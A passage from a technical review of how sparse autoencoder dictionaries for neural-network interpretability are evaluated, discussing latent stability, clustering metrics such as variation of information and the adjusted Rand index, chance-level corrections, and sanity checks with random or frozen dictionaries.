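They first checked whether latents persist as dictionaries grow. Of the 4,096 latents in one of the smaller dictionaries, 72.6% for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in every larger dictionary (8,000, 16,000, 32,000, 65,000 and 131,000 latents). Matching latents by when they were active, instead of by direction, gave 59.7% and 66.4%. More common latents were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts.

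They also trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on different collections of text, including some built from Wikipedia and some not. Pairs of dictionaries shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. By comparison, pairs of collections shared at most 15% of their principal components, the directions in which the data vary most, and usually almost none. This shows that similar data alone don't produce similar directions. Principal components are a fairly weak baseline, though, because they are known to change with the data.

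Peng, Kleinberg and Garg tested the prediction that a general latent lost to splitting should return in a larger dictionary, using words beginning with "a". With 512 latents, one latent was active on at least 88% of the words starting with each of "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 latents, the closest equivalent was still active on every "ah" word but on only 24 to 39% of the words in the other groups, which now had latents of their own. With 131,072 latents, one latent was again active on at least 93% of the words in every group, and the narrower groups also had separate latents. Their explanation is that the medium dictionary merges the general direction with each specific one because it lacks room to keep them separate.

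The decline and return disappeared when the small dictionaries were allowed as many active latents as the largest. This suggests that the smaller dictionaries had too few active latents, and that dictionary size was not the main cause of the splitting. It fits the earlier result that a sparsity penalty rewards combined latents. Some of the disagreement between dictionaries of different sizes may therefore come from poor settings.

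These tests cover only two embedding models. Most work on sparse autoencoders uses the internal activations of models that generate text, which Peng, Kleinberg and Garg name as the next thing to test. Persistence shows only that training keeps finding the same directions. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg did not intervene on the latents to check that either model uses them. The two models also do not yet appear to share one set of features. Their largest dictionaries had about 11,000 matching latents, or 8%, when matched by activity with a correlation threshold of 0.7.

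### Which results conflict

Paulo and Belrose measured the share of latents that two dictionaries have in common, while the new theory concerns the number, so their conclusion that autoencoders "seem to diverge, rather than converge, with increasing scale" doesn't necessarily contradict it. They found that 42% of latents were shared between dictionaries of 32,768, or about 13,800 latents, and 30% between dictionaries of 131,072, or about 39,300. Those figures come from different language models, so they can't establish a trend, but they show how the number can rise while the share falls. The theory's guarantee also covers a smaller share of the dictionary as it grows. The 70% of latents that persist from a dictionary of 4,096 would make up only about 2% of one with 131,072.

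The theorem is also consistent with Gerasimov and colleagues' artificial example. Any three directions in a plane have a combination that cancels out, so the 20 features in that plane violate the theorem's condition that directions must be distinct. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee a single answer in this case, and the autoencoders didn't settle on one. It remains unknown how many of a real network's features are packed together that tightly.

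The theorem also doesn't cover the explanations that Méloux and colleagues counted, which describe how a network computes its output. It concerns the directions that make up activations at one point in a network. Even if every layer had a unique dictionary, there could still be several descriptions of how the network computes one layer's activations from the previous layer's.

Paulo and Belrose found TopK autoencoders less stable than the older type, but according to Brzozowski and Chung, Song and colleagues found the opposite in the settings they chose. Differences in how many latents are never active may explain part of the disagreement. A later comparison by Gerasimov and colleagues supports Paulo and Belrose, at least for GPT-2.

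Two studies disagree about what larger dictionaries will show. Leask and colleagues took the combined latents in their GPT-2 dictionaries as evidence that no dictionary size gives a complete set of indivisible features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg expect combined latents only in dictionaries that are too small or allow too few active latents, and expect them to separate once both limits are raised enough. The largest dictionaries in the two studies were about the same size, but they came from different kinds of model and used different sparsity settings, so neither result refutes the other.

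Even if the theory is right, groupings that cut across each other, such as Topic and Language, can both be valid parts of one complete dictionary. A reference that lists only topics likewise contains only part of that dictionary.

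## Can a score accept concept lists that group the data differently?

Rules that don't penalize differences in detail do not help when two groupings cross. On the 60 mathematics texts, the Global Consistency Error (GCE) between Coarse and Topic is 0 because one refines the other. Between Topic and Language it is 0.48, although both groupings are sensible. That is higher than the average of 0.39 that Martin and colleagues found for outlines of two unrelated photographs.

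The 0.48 comes from the 60:40 mix of English and French in every topic. For an English text, 40% of its topic group is in the other language, and for a French text 60% is, so the average error is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. In the other direction the average is 0.61, and GCE is the smaller of the two. The local version uses the smaller error for each text, which lowers the error only for the 12 French algebra texts and brings the average down to 0.46.

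### How much one grouping reveals about another

Variation of information describes the conflict more exactly. Meilă, in *Comparing Clusterings by the Variation of Information*, introduced it as the information lost and gained in changing from one grouping, C, to another, C′:

VI(C, C′) = H(C) + H(C′) − 2·I(C, C′)

H is the entropy of a grouping, the average number of bits it takes to say which group a text belongs to. I is the mutual information, the number of bits saved by already knowing the text's group in the other grouping. For the mathematics texts:

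H(Topic) = ½·log₂ 2 + ⅓·log₂ 3 + ⅙·log₂ 6 = 0.50 + 0.53 + 0.43 = 1.46

H(Language) = 0.6·log₂(1/0.6) + 0.4·log₂(1/0.4) = 0.44 + 0.53 = 0.97

Knowing a text's topic doesn't help to guess its language, so I is 0 and the variation of information is 1.46 + 0.97 = 2.43 bits. Unlike GCE, this measure also counts refinement as a difference, so Coarse is 1.46 bits from Topic. But it gives a larger distance when groupings cross. In the picture of two puppies, Ben's answer, which only separates them, is 0.67 bits from Ann's. Dee's answer, which also attaches the second puppy to the background, is 1.33 bits from Ann's, because turning Ann's answer into Dee's takes a split and then a merger.

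*Comparing Clusterings* (Meilă, 2005) proves that only this measure and its rescaled versions have a certain set of convenient properties. Distances add up along a series of splits and mergers, and a change inside one group counts in proportion to that group's size. No measure with these properties can have a fixed maximum, so a score from 0 to 1 must give up one of them. The Rand index, for example, weights a change inside a group by the square of that group's share of the data, so reorganising a tenth of the data gets a weight of one hundredth.

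Variation of information is hard to use on dictionaries for two reasons. The first is that it compares groupings in which each text belongs to one group or is divided among the groups, whereas a text can fully activate dozens of latents at once. The white paper *Benchmarking in cluster analysis* (2018) makes the same objection to using the adjusted Rand index on anything but partitions. A scorer could treat each combination of active latents as a group, but in a large dictionary nearly every text would then form its own group.

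The other, more basic obstacle is that the distance between two groupings cannot show whether the one that crosses the reference is sensible or random. If someone sorted the 60 texts by tossing a coin, the result would have an entropy of about 1 bit and share almost no information with Topic. It would therefore be about 2.4 bits from Topic, the same distance as Language. Telling a sensible grouping from a random one requires other evidence, such as a second list.

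### Several lists, kept whole or pooled

Suppose the scorer has a topic list (algebra, geometry, analysis) and a language list (English mathematics, French mathematics). Averaging the variation of information over the two lists doesn't distinguish between Topic, Language, Coarse and the six-way division by both topic and language, because all four score 1.22 bits.

F1 scores leave the scorer more choices, which two more dictionaries help illustrate. Combined has all five latents from Topic and Language. Patchwork has only an algebra latent and a French mathematics latent, so 18 of the 60 texts activate neither. For the first three columns of the table, the scorer finds the best latent for each concept and averages the F1 scores over the list. For the last column, the scorer pools the five concepts, finds the best concept for each latent and averages over the latents.

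| | Best list | Worst list | Average of both lists | Pooled concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Topic | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Language | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Patchwork | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Combined | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Keeping only the score from the best-matching list means that a dictionary doesn't lose points because the scorer happened to choose a list of topics. It also denies full credit for mixing parts of different lists, so Patchwork, which completes neither list, scores 0.77. The drawback is that Combined earns nothing for its extra latents. SAM 3's benchmark applies this rule to human-drawn outlines, but nobody seems to have tried it on trained dictionaries with whole ontologies as the alternatives.

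Pooling allows mixing, which is reasonable because a network may well track language for some subjects and not for others. But pooling also gives Patchwork a perfect score. Averaging over concepts instead of latents would reveal the gaps, but it would amount to requiring coverage of every list.

That demand is reasonable because one dictionary has room for both groupings, and it is the only rule in the table that ranks Combined above Topic. Scoring each dictionary by its worst list is a poor way to enforce it, because Patchwork, which is mediocre on both lists, then beats Topic. Averaging the scores across lists avoids this problem here. Both methods penalise a dictionary for lacking a distinction that the network may never make, and each added list favours larger dictionaries.

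### Five biological databases at once

Pooling is the version that researchers have used on real dictionaries. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained dictionaries on every layer of Geneformer and scGPT, two models that learn from gene activity in single cells. For each latent, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes that activated it most and tested whether they were over-represented under any term in five databases. These cover biological processes and pathways (Gene Ontology, KEGG and Reactome), protein interactions (STRING) and the genes that each regulatory protein controls (TRRUST). A latent counted as annotated if it had a significant match in any database after correction for the number of tests. By this standard, 52.4% of Geneformer's latents and 31.0% of scGPT's were annotated.

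The databases are less independent than Topic and Language. A latent for cell division matched terms in four of them, and annotated Geneformer latents averaged almost eight matching terms each. In the early layers, Gene Ontology supplied 8,500 to 10,150 matches per layer and TRRUST only 133 to 164, so a pooled rate mostly reflects processes and pathways, with very little contribution from regulation.

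That imbalance matters because the models did badly on regulation. Kendiukhov used data from experiments that turned down individual genes and checked whether the latents responding to each change were specific to the genes that the affected protein regulates. This was true for 3 of 48 regulatory proteins. Anyone who saw only the 52.4% would miss this. Dictionaries trained on cells from several tissues raised the count to 5 of 48, and Kendiukhov concluded that the models, not the dictionaries, were the main limitation. That result makes it less likely that the dictionaries were limited by too narrow a range of training cells, but they could have been limited in other ways.

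### Comparing spaces instead of latents

Some crossings disappear once the scorer stops comparing latents one by one. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* compares small groups of latents by the space they span. The 2026 paper concerns a model that predicts protein structures. For each target latent and each training run, it collects up to eight latents whose activity correlates with the target's at 0.15 or more. It then finds the principal angles between the groups' spaces: the smallest angle between a direction in one and a direction in the other, then the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to those, and so on. The score for d angles is

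s = (1/d) · Σ cos² θᵢ

Two sets of latents that span the same space score 1, even if one set is a rotation of the other. The two dictionaries of three latents whose best cosine similarity was 2/3 would therefore count as equal. Random d-dimensional spaces score about d/384 in this model, or 0.02 for groups of eight latents.

Comparing subspaces removes differences that come only from the choice of axes, but the Topic and Language dictionaries contain different information, so they would still count as different. If we measure topic and language as departures from the average mathematics text, Topic's latents span the general mathematics direction and two topic dimensions, while Language's latents span the mathematics direction and one language dimension. If topic and language vary at right angles, the principal angles are 0° and 90° and the score is 0.50, all of it from the mathematics direction.

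It also works only for small groups. A dictionary with many more latents than the activation has dimensions normally spans the whole space, so any two such dictionaries would score 1. Somebody has to choose the groups, and that choice is itself a decomposition. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) clustered latents by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from each cluster alone and took the main directions of each reconstruction. The resulting subspaces were clearly better than those from the other baseline methods, but the paper calls the partition only "somewhat meaningful".

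On GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues trained a classifier on the directions in one dictionary to separate the latents that almost never reappear from the rest, so they did not need to choose small groups by hand. The classifier worked about as well on dictionaries from other random seeds, with an F1 of around 0.7, so these latents occupy a recognisable region in every run.

### Equal up to a permitted change

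Subspace scores are one case of a general approach from research on identifiability, which asks when data determine a model's parts uniquely, and on disentanglement, which tries to separate the factors behind the data. Researchers state in advance which differences do not count. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, define two dictionaries as consistent if, after reordering, a permitted transformation T turns each direction a′ in one into its partner a in the other:

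aᵢ = T(a′ⱼ), where j is the partner of i

In their strong version, T may only rescale each direction or flip its sign. The mean correlation coefficient, the average cosine similarity after one-to-one matching, measures how closely two dictionaries meet this condition. Pairs of TopK dictionaries for a language model reached about 0.80.

This approach is appealing because theory can determine which transformations to permit. If no data could ever distinguish a direction from a longer copy of itself, a score should treat the two as the same. But each permitted transformation needs a good reason. If only rescaling is allowed, the rotated dictionaries count as different. No rescaling turns Topic into Language, so the strong version treats them as inconsistent. Allowing any reversible linear map would make every two sets of three independent directions count as the same, including random ones.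 Song and colleagues call subspace alignment and functional equivalence important but leave both to future work.

Their artificial data also include a case where strict matching gives too low a score. When they gave an autoencoder 160 latents for 80 known directions, it learned several good latents for each direction. Each run recovered the known directions well, but the runs agreed less with one another because the matching could pair different copies. Matching directions can also give too high a score, as Bal's silent latents showed. In a test by Choi and colleagues, the learned directions of an ordinary autoencoder had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 with the true ones, but its weights had a correlation of only 0.83 with the true weights. Recomputing the weights for each input, with the directions fixed, raised the correlation to 0.98.

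*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) defines equivalence by computation instead of direction. Two explanations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. The paper's test makes variants of each network by altering parts that do not affect the behaviour in question. A pair of networks scores near 1 if each network's activations are no closer to those of its own variants than to those of the other network, and 0 if they are always closer to those of its own variants.

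They built six algorithms by hand for deciding whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10, with 100 variants of each. Four algorithms sort the numbers and two count them. Different sorting algorithms scored an average of 0.43 when compared with one another, while sorting and counting algorithms averaged 0.01. On a task of naming who receives something, GPT-2 and Pythia models scored 0.13 across families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. The test can therefore give partial credit for similar algorithms without anyone having to name them, but researchers must already know which parts of each network matter. The test also compares two networks, whereas Topic and Language describe the same one, so it would have to be adapted to compare dictionaries.

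### Reporting every explanation that passes

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes changing what a method submits. If several explanations fit equally well, the method should report all of them, or in practice a confidence set, instead of an arbitrary one. Whether they fit depends on the task, which has three parts: the questions the explanation must answer and how often each arises (μ), the explanations allowed (𝓔), and a measure of error (D). The error of an explanation e is the average over questions q:

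L(e) = E[ D(true answer to q, e's answer to q) ]

The paper works through a network with one on-off input, X. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is on if either node is on. If a circuit only has to match the network's output, three circuits have no error: A alone, B alone, and both together. Preferring simpler circuits rules out the third, which is the only one that describes the whole network, and leaves the other two tied because they are mirror images. Requiring circuits to predict the effects of interventions as well solves the problem. When a researcher forces A on, the output is on whatever X is, but the circuit with B alone predicts that the output still follows X. The circuit with A alone fails in the same way when B is forced on, so only the circuit with both nodes makes the right predictions.

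Much the same applies to Topic and Language. If they are scored only on how well they reconstruct the activations, they can tie, and both should then be reported. If the task also asks about the effects of removing the algebra direction or the French direction, neither dictionary is enough to answer every question, but Combined is, provided the task allows two active latents per text. In this case, the disagreement arose because the task tested only reconstruction and allowed too few active latents.

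When some allowed explanation is exactly right, adding questions to a test can shrink the set of perfect explanations but never enlarge it, so removing questions can't make an explanation unique. But in a large network, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will separate the candidates, and the set may be far too big to list. Méloux and colleagues found more than 45,000 explanations for one tiny network. Gerasimov and colleagues come closest to a practical version of such a list by using 96 dictionaries to measure how often each latent reappears. That rate describes what training tends to find, though, not which decompositions pass a test.

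A set also needs a rule for scoring it. If a method earns credit whenever its set contains the reference, it can raise its score by submitting a bigger set, just as an extra mask can never lower SAM's best-of-three result. The rule would have to penalize larger sets.

### Who decides that a list is valid?

All the rules that use concept lists assume that somebody has approved the lists. Hennig (2017), in *Cluster validation by measurement of clustering characteristics relevant to the user*, argues that different groupings of one data set can be best for different aims, and leaves users to weight the criteria to suit their aims. *Benchmarking in cluster analysis* recommends that researchers choose and justify their criteria before looking at results, and rank those criteria by importance, as clinical trials do with primary and secondary outcomes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges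 that its framework does not stop researchers from choosing a task that favours a preferred explanation; it only requires them to report the choice.

A concept list is harder to tailor to a dictionary if the list existed first. Biologists wrote the Gene Ontology for their own purposes, so nobody could have fitted it to Geneformer's latents. A list that researchers compile by reading a dictionary's most active examples will match that dictionary almost by construction. However, age and formality don't guarantee a neutral list. *Disentangling concept semantics via multilingual averaging in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) takes its concepts from a formal ontology and acknowledges that both the ontology and the method of turning it into text may reflect idiosyncratic design choices. Many of its concepts also lack a reference match.

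A concept list can be valid for the subject and still be a bad test of a network. In *InterPLM* (2024), a study of protein models, dictionaries for networks with randomised weights had hundreds of latents strongly associated with single types of amino acid, but none that matched concepts in Swiss-Prot, a database of annotated proteins. Amino acid types are real biological categories, but they are already present in the input, so finding them shows little about what a network has learned. The regulatory lists are the opposite case, because they are valid biology that Geneformer hardly seems to represent. Approving a list therefore involves two decisions. People who know the subject can decide whether the list is valid, but deciding whether it is a good test requires evidence about the network.

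### Latents on no list

Most dictionaries contain latents that match none of the lists, however many the scorer accepts. In each layer of Geneformer, 41% to 55% of the active latents had no annotation from any of the five databases. In scGPT, the range was 66% to 71%. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested dictionaries of 20,480 latents against 476 Swiss-Prot concepts. Latents in the best dictionary matched 233 of the concepts with an F1 above 0.5, forming 2,677 latent-concept pairs. Even if every pair involved a different latent, 87% of the dictionary would match none of the concepts at that threshold.

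Counting all 17,803 unmatched latents as false alarms would be unreasonable, because panoptic quality could then not exceed 0.03, however well the other latents fitted. It would also lower a dictionary's score for gaps in the concept list. *InterPLM* describes a cluster of latents with no Swiss-Prot label that turned out to respond to glycosyltransferases, a family of enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. Kendiukhov found the lowest annotation rate in the middle of Geneformer, 45.4% compared with 58.6% in the first layer, and suggests that intermediate steps of a computation are harder to map to a single term. A score that treated unlisted latents as errors would therefore favour dictionaries for the layers whose latents best match established terms.

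Ignoring unlisted latents is too generous, because some are surely noise. Association with known latents is weak evidence that an unlisted one is meaningful. Kendiukhov grouped latents that tend to be active together, and the groups, each with a biological theme, included at least 96% of the active latents in every Geneformer layer. An unlisted latent therefore nearly always shares a group with annotated ones. But each layer has only 6 to 12 groups, so membership is little help in identifying what a particular latent detects.

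The fairest treatment is to count latents that match no listed concept separately, as neither right nor wrong, and test a random sample of them. If a description written from some examples predicts when a latent is active on new ones, and removing the latent has a consistent effect, the list is missing a valid concept. The scorer can then estimate how many of the untested latents deserve credit, without adding the new concepts to the list used to score the dictionary that suggested them.

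## What stops a lenient score from rewarding meaningless decompositions?

A lenient score accepts coalitions of latents, finer latents and several concept lists, which gives any decomposition, even a meaningless one, more ways to match something. The usual safeguards are to subtract the score expected by chance and to test the score on decompositions known to be wrong.

### How extra candidates raise a score

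Suppose a dictionary has no latent for a concept, and each irrelevant latent's score against that concept is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. One latent averages 0.5. If the scorer keeps the best of n independent latents, the result is below x only when all n scores are below x, which has probability xⁿ. The average best score is therefore

E[best of n] = ∫₀¹ (1 − xⁿ) dx = n/(n + 1)

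With ten latents that is 0.91, and with a thousand it is 0.999.

In practice, irrelevant latents mostly have low F1 scores, so the inflation is slower. Take the 10 analysis texts in the collection of 100, and latents that are each active on 10 texts picked at random:

| Random latents to choose from | Average F1 of the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.45 |
| 4,096 | 0.51 |
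| 98,304 | 0.60 |

More labelled texts help a lot. With 10,000 in the same proportions, the best of 4,096 random latents would score only about 0.13.

Coalitions add to the problem because there are so many of them. 4,096 latents can form about 11 billion groups of three. In the example, the best random latent usually catches five of the ten analysis texts, for an F1 of 0.50. More often than not, another latent in the dictionary catches at least four of the other five, and the pair scores at least 0.60.

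Extra references inflate scores in the same way. If irrelevant references also score uniformly between 0 and 1, keeping the best of three raises the average from 0.50 to 0.75. Whole concept lists inflate scores less, because a list's score is an average over many concepts and some of the chance variation cancels out. Pooled lists are riskier, because a latent tested at the usual 5% significance level matches a single irrelevant list by chance 5% of the time, but matches at least one of five independent lists 23% of the time. Kendiukhov avoided this with the five biological databases by correcting for the number of tests.

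*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because they deliberately used a standard analysis that did not correct for the number of brain locations tested, they found some that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures.

### Subtracting the chance level

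The adjusted Rand index rescales the plain Rand index, the share of pairs on which two groupings agree, so that random groupings average 0 and identical ones score 1:

adjusted score = (observed − expected) / (maximum − expected)

The expected score is the average for random groupings with the same group sizes. Suppose one grouping puts a of the M pairs together, the other puts b together, and t pairs are together in both. Random groupings of those sizes would share ab/M pairs on average, so

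adjusted Rand index = (t − ab/M) / (½(a + b) − ab/M)

The 60 mathematics texts make 1,770 pairs. Topic puts 670 together, Language 906, and both agree on 334. Chance would give 670 × 906/1,770 = 343, so the adjusted index is (334 − 343)/(788 − 343) = −0.02. With Topic as the reference, other answers compare as follows:

| Answer | Rand index | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Topic and language together (six groups) | 0.81 | 0.55 |
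| Every text in its own group | 0.62 | 0 |
| Random split into two groups of 30 (average) | 0.50 | 0 |
| Language | 0.49 | −0.02 |
| All texts in one group | 0.38 | 0 |

The adjustment removes the credit for putting every text in its own group, a grouping that scored higher than Language on the plain index. But Language still scores no better than a random split, so chance correction doesn't solve the problem that variation of information had with crossing groupings.

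The normalised probabilistic Rand index applies the same formula to several annotators. It estimates the expected score from human segmentations across the whole collection of photographs, so a segmentation gets no credit for features that would fit any photograph.

For dictionaries, the score expected by chance has to come from the same search as the observed score. If the best of ten irrelevant latents scores 0.91 on average, correcting for the chance level of one latent gives a seemingly excellent (0.91 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.82. Correcting for the chance level of the best of ten, which is 0.91, gives 0. Klotz and colleagues followed this principle when they subtracted an untrained dictionary's score from each coalition score.

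### Comparing with a random network

What counts as chance depends on what the researcher randomises. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the whole method on B copies of the network with random weights, then calculating

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

Twenty copies are enough for a p-value just below 0.05. The paper used 100 random copies of the language model BERT. Simple classifiers trained on each layer's activations did much better than guessing at predicting whether film reviews were positive, but no layer of the real network did significantly better than the random copies. When the task was predicting parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies significantly. The other layers may still contain this information, because much of it is already present in the vectors for individual words before the network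 processes them.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, made a similar comparison for sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model described each latent, and the score measured how well the description helped a language model recognise the words that activated the latent. For the largest network, latents from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained model. Scores fell to near chance only when the researchers gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared.

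The descriptions of the random networks' latents were correct. Those latents tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, which is easy to describe, whereas the trained network's latents became less tied to single tokens in later layers. A random network preserves much of its input's structure, which a dictionary can find. The description score is therefore evidence that a latent responds to something recognisable, but not that the network learned it. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in smaller networks. The chess benchmark also separates trained from untrained networks well, probably because a board position depends on many moves and can't be read from a single token.

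### Dictionaries with frozen random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues randomised the dictionary instead of the network. They began with artificial activations, each combining about 20 of 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. They gave every autoencoder the correct number of latents, both in total and active at once.

When all features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features (BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200), while TopK recovered 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Reconstruction quality would not have shown which dictionary was better. The features occurred independently, which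 is unrealistic, but TopK also did best in a repeat of the comparison on SynthSAEBench, whose features are correlated.

Nobody can count recovered features in a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues asked whether a dictionary needs to learn its features to score well. For Gemma 2 2B, they trained ordinary autoencoders alongside three handicapped versions:

- Frozen decoder: each latent adds a random direction that never changes, but training can still determine when the latent is active.
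- Soft-frozen decoder: each latent's direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.
- Frozen encoder: random directions determine what each latent responds to, and training sets only its threshold and the direction it adds.

In the main results, frozen dictionaries scored 0.87 on interpretability (0.90 for trained ones), 0.69 on sparse probing (0.72) and 0.73 on causal editing (0.72). The interpretability score measures how accurately a language model, given a latent's description, can predict which texts activate that latent. The editing test, RAVEL, changes latents to make the model, for example, place Paris in Japan while still giving French as Parisians' language.

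If a frozen dictionary's score is the chance level, training moved the probing score only a tenth of the way from chance to perfect, and the interpretability score about a quarter of the way. It did not improve editing at all. But the three headline figures do not come from one frozen dictionary, as the averages for the BatchTopK design show:

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
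|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Each version does best on a test that its constraint affects least. Probing uses only the latents' activity, which comes from the encoder, and the encoder can still learn when the decoder is frozen. The version with a frozen encoder is therefore the fairer comparison for probing, and it scores 0.64. It also does much worse on interpretability, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7. Editing depends on the decoder's directions, and the score drops to 0.55 when they are completely frozen.

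The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a real feature at right angles to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Under a stricter limit of 0.95, that second similarity can be at most 0.31. The decoder's editing score under this limit was 0.68, still close to the trained dictionary's 0.72, so the objection weakens the result but doesn't overturn it.

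Korznikov and colleagues also compared trained and frozen dictionaries across three layers in two language models. The trained ones were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing, 20 of 30 on editing and all 30 on variance explained. Each dictionary had only three training runs, so a non-significant difference is weak evidence that the two kinds perform equally well. The experiments show that a dictionary can achieve most of a normal score without learning much of what the score is supposed to measure. They don't show that trained dictionaries are no better than random ones, and the researchers describe their findings as a criticism of evaluation methods, not of sparse autoencoders in general.

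### An audit of the standard benchmark

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited six SAEBench tests, partly with more drastic controls. One control was a dictionary with entirely random weights but the usual number of active latents. Another kept each latent's activity but shuffled the directions, so that every latent added another latent's direction.

| Score | Intact | Shuffled directions | Entirely random |
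|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (five latents) | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Automated descriptions | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Spurious Correlation Removal | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The random dictionary scores lower on every test, but someone who saw only its probing score of 0.74 might think its directions were meaningful. Probing and automated descriptions cannot detect shuffled directions, so neither score is evidence that a dictionary's directions are right.

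A test can fail meaningless dictionaries and still rank worse dictionaries above a perfect one. Spurious Correlation Removal, a test of disentanglement, trains a classifier to recognise professions from misleading examples, such as a set in which all the doctors are men. It then removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Both faulty dictionaries fail this test, but Chanin also built a perfect dictionary for artificial data, with 4,096 of the true directions and exactly correct activity, and it ranked below 11 of 35 trained dictionaries. When the test removed 500 latents instead of the usual ten, dictionaries with more accurate directions tended to score lower, with a rank correlation of −0.64.

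Chanin also scored the same dictionary five times with different random seeds to see how much the results varied. If two dictionaries are each scored once, the difference between them is reliable only if it exceeds 0.008 on the 113-data-set version of probing with five latents, or 0.035 on the older version with one latent. The frozen decoder scored only 0.03 below the trained dictionary on the older version, although averaging over three runs makes that comparison somewhat more reliable.

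Differences between similar dictionaries are even harder to detect. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design from three seeds each, and only 7 of 34 scores showed differences between the variants that clearly exceeded noise. Four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several other scores, including probing with one latent, a different variant scored best for each seed. Trying many scores and reporting the most favourable one would be another best-of-many search.

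### Four checks for a lenient score

These failures suggest four checks:

1. Random and trivial decompositions should score low after the same search that the real one gets.
2. A decomposition known to be valid should score high, even if it differs from the reference.
3. Unrelated data should score low. The data could be segmentations of another photograph, a network with random weights, or shuffled labels.
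4. The scorer should choose the match on one set of data and test it on another.

The table gives the results for some existing scores. A dash means that none of the studies discussed so far settles the matter.

| Score | Random or trivial answers | Valid alternatives | Unrelated data | New data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley consistency errors | Fails | Passes for finer and coarser answers, fails for crossing ones | Passes | No match to choose |
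| Adjusted Rand index | Passes | Partial credit for finer answers, none for crossing ones | Passes on average | No match to choose |
| Chess board reconstruction | — | Passes for split latents | Passes for an untrained network | Passes |
| Sparse probing | Partly passes | Passes for split latents if it uses enough of them | Mixed | Passes |
| Automated descriptions | Partly passes | — | Fails for large random networks | Passes |
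| Causal editing | Passes for fully random dictionaries, fails for soft-frozen ones | — | — | — |
| Spurious Correlation Removal | Passes | Fails even for a perfect dictionary | — | Passes |
| Coalition matching | Corrects for untrained dictionaries | Passes for finer latents only | — | Often fails on edited images |

The mixed result for probing comes from Chanin's tests on features too rare for the dictionary to represent. Scores on those features should depend little on the dictionary's quality. That was roughly true in the standard artificial data, but not in two variants where features were more common or varied more in strength.

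Testing on new data is the simplest protection against high scores that come from a lucky search. The best of 4,096 random latents averaged 0.51 on the analysis texts used to choose it, but would average 0.10 again on 100 new texts. The same test works for choosing coalitions or whole concept lists. It doesn't work when the scorer makes a new choice for each answer, as when a benchmark keeps the best of SAM's three masks for every image. In that case, the benchmark can instead score the mask that SAM ranks highest.

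Testing on new data can't reveal that a consistent match is irrelevant. A latent that is active on every text has an F1 of 0.75 for "mathematics" in any sample with the same proportion of mathematics texts, and a tennis latent will keep matching "sports ball" on new photographs from the same source. Comparing scores with those of trivial answers catches the always-active latent, and testing on edited images catches the tennis latent.

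The least tested requirement is that a score give credit to a valid alternative. Chanin's perfect dictionary contained the same features as the reference, and labels that combined two or three features tested only differences in detail. A test for crossing decompositions could use artificial activations with both topic and language directions, then score a dictionary that has only the language latents against a reference that includes both lists. The language dictionary should score clearly higher than a dictionary of the same size that groups the texts at random. None of the scores in the table has been tested this way on trained dictionaries.

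Computing time is a poor reason to skip the other checks. Each of Korznikov and colleagues' dictionaries took about 12 hours to train on one GPU, so training frozen versions adds noticeably to the work, but shuffling the labels only requires repeating the matching. The researchers advise comparing a new design with all three frozen versions on every score that allows the comparison, and interpreting each gap separately instead of giving a single verdict. Separate readings matter because a frozen decoder is a weak control for probing but a strong one for editing.

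## Should a decomposition be judged by its use instead?

Every score so far compares a decomposition with some reference. An old objection is that matching a reference is the wrong goal. Martin and colleagues report that Borra and Sarkar thought researchers could evaluate a grouping of pixels only within a task, such as object recognition. On that view, whether the line between two puppies belongs in a segmentation depends on what the segmentation is for. Counting the dogs requires the line, but separating animals from grass doesn't.

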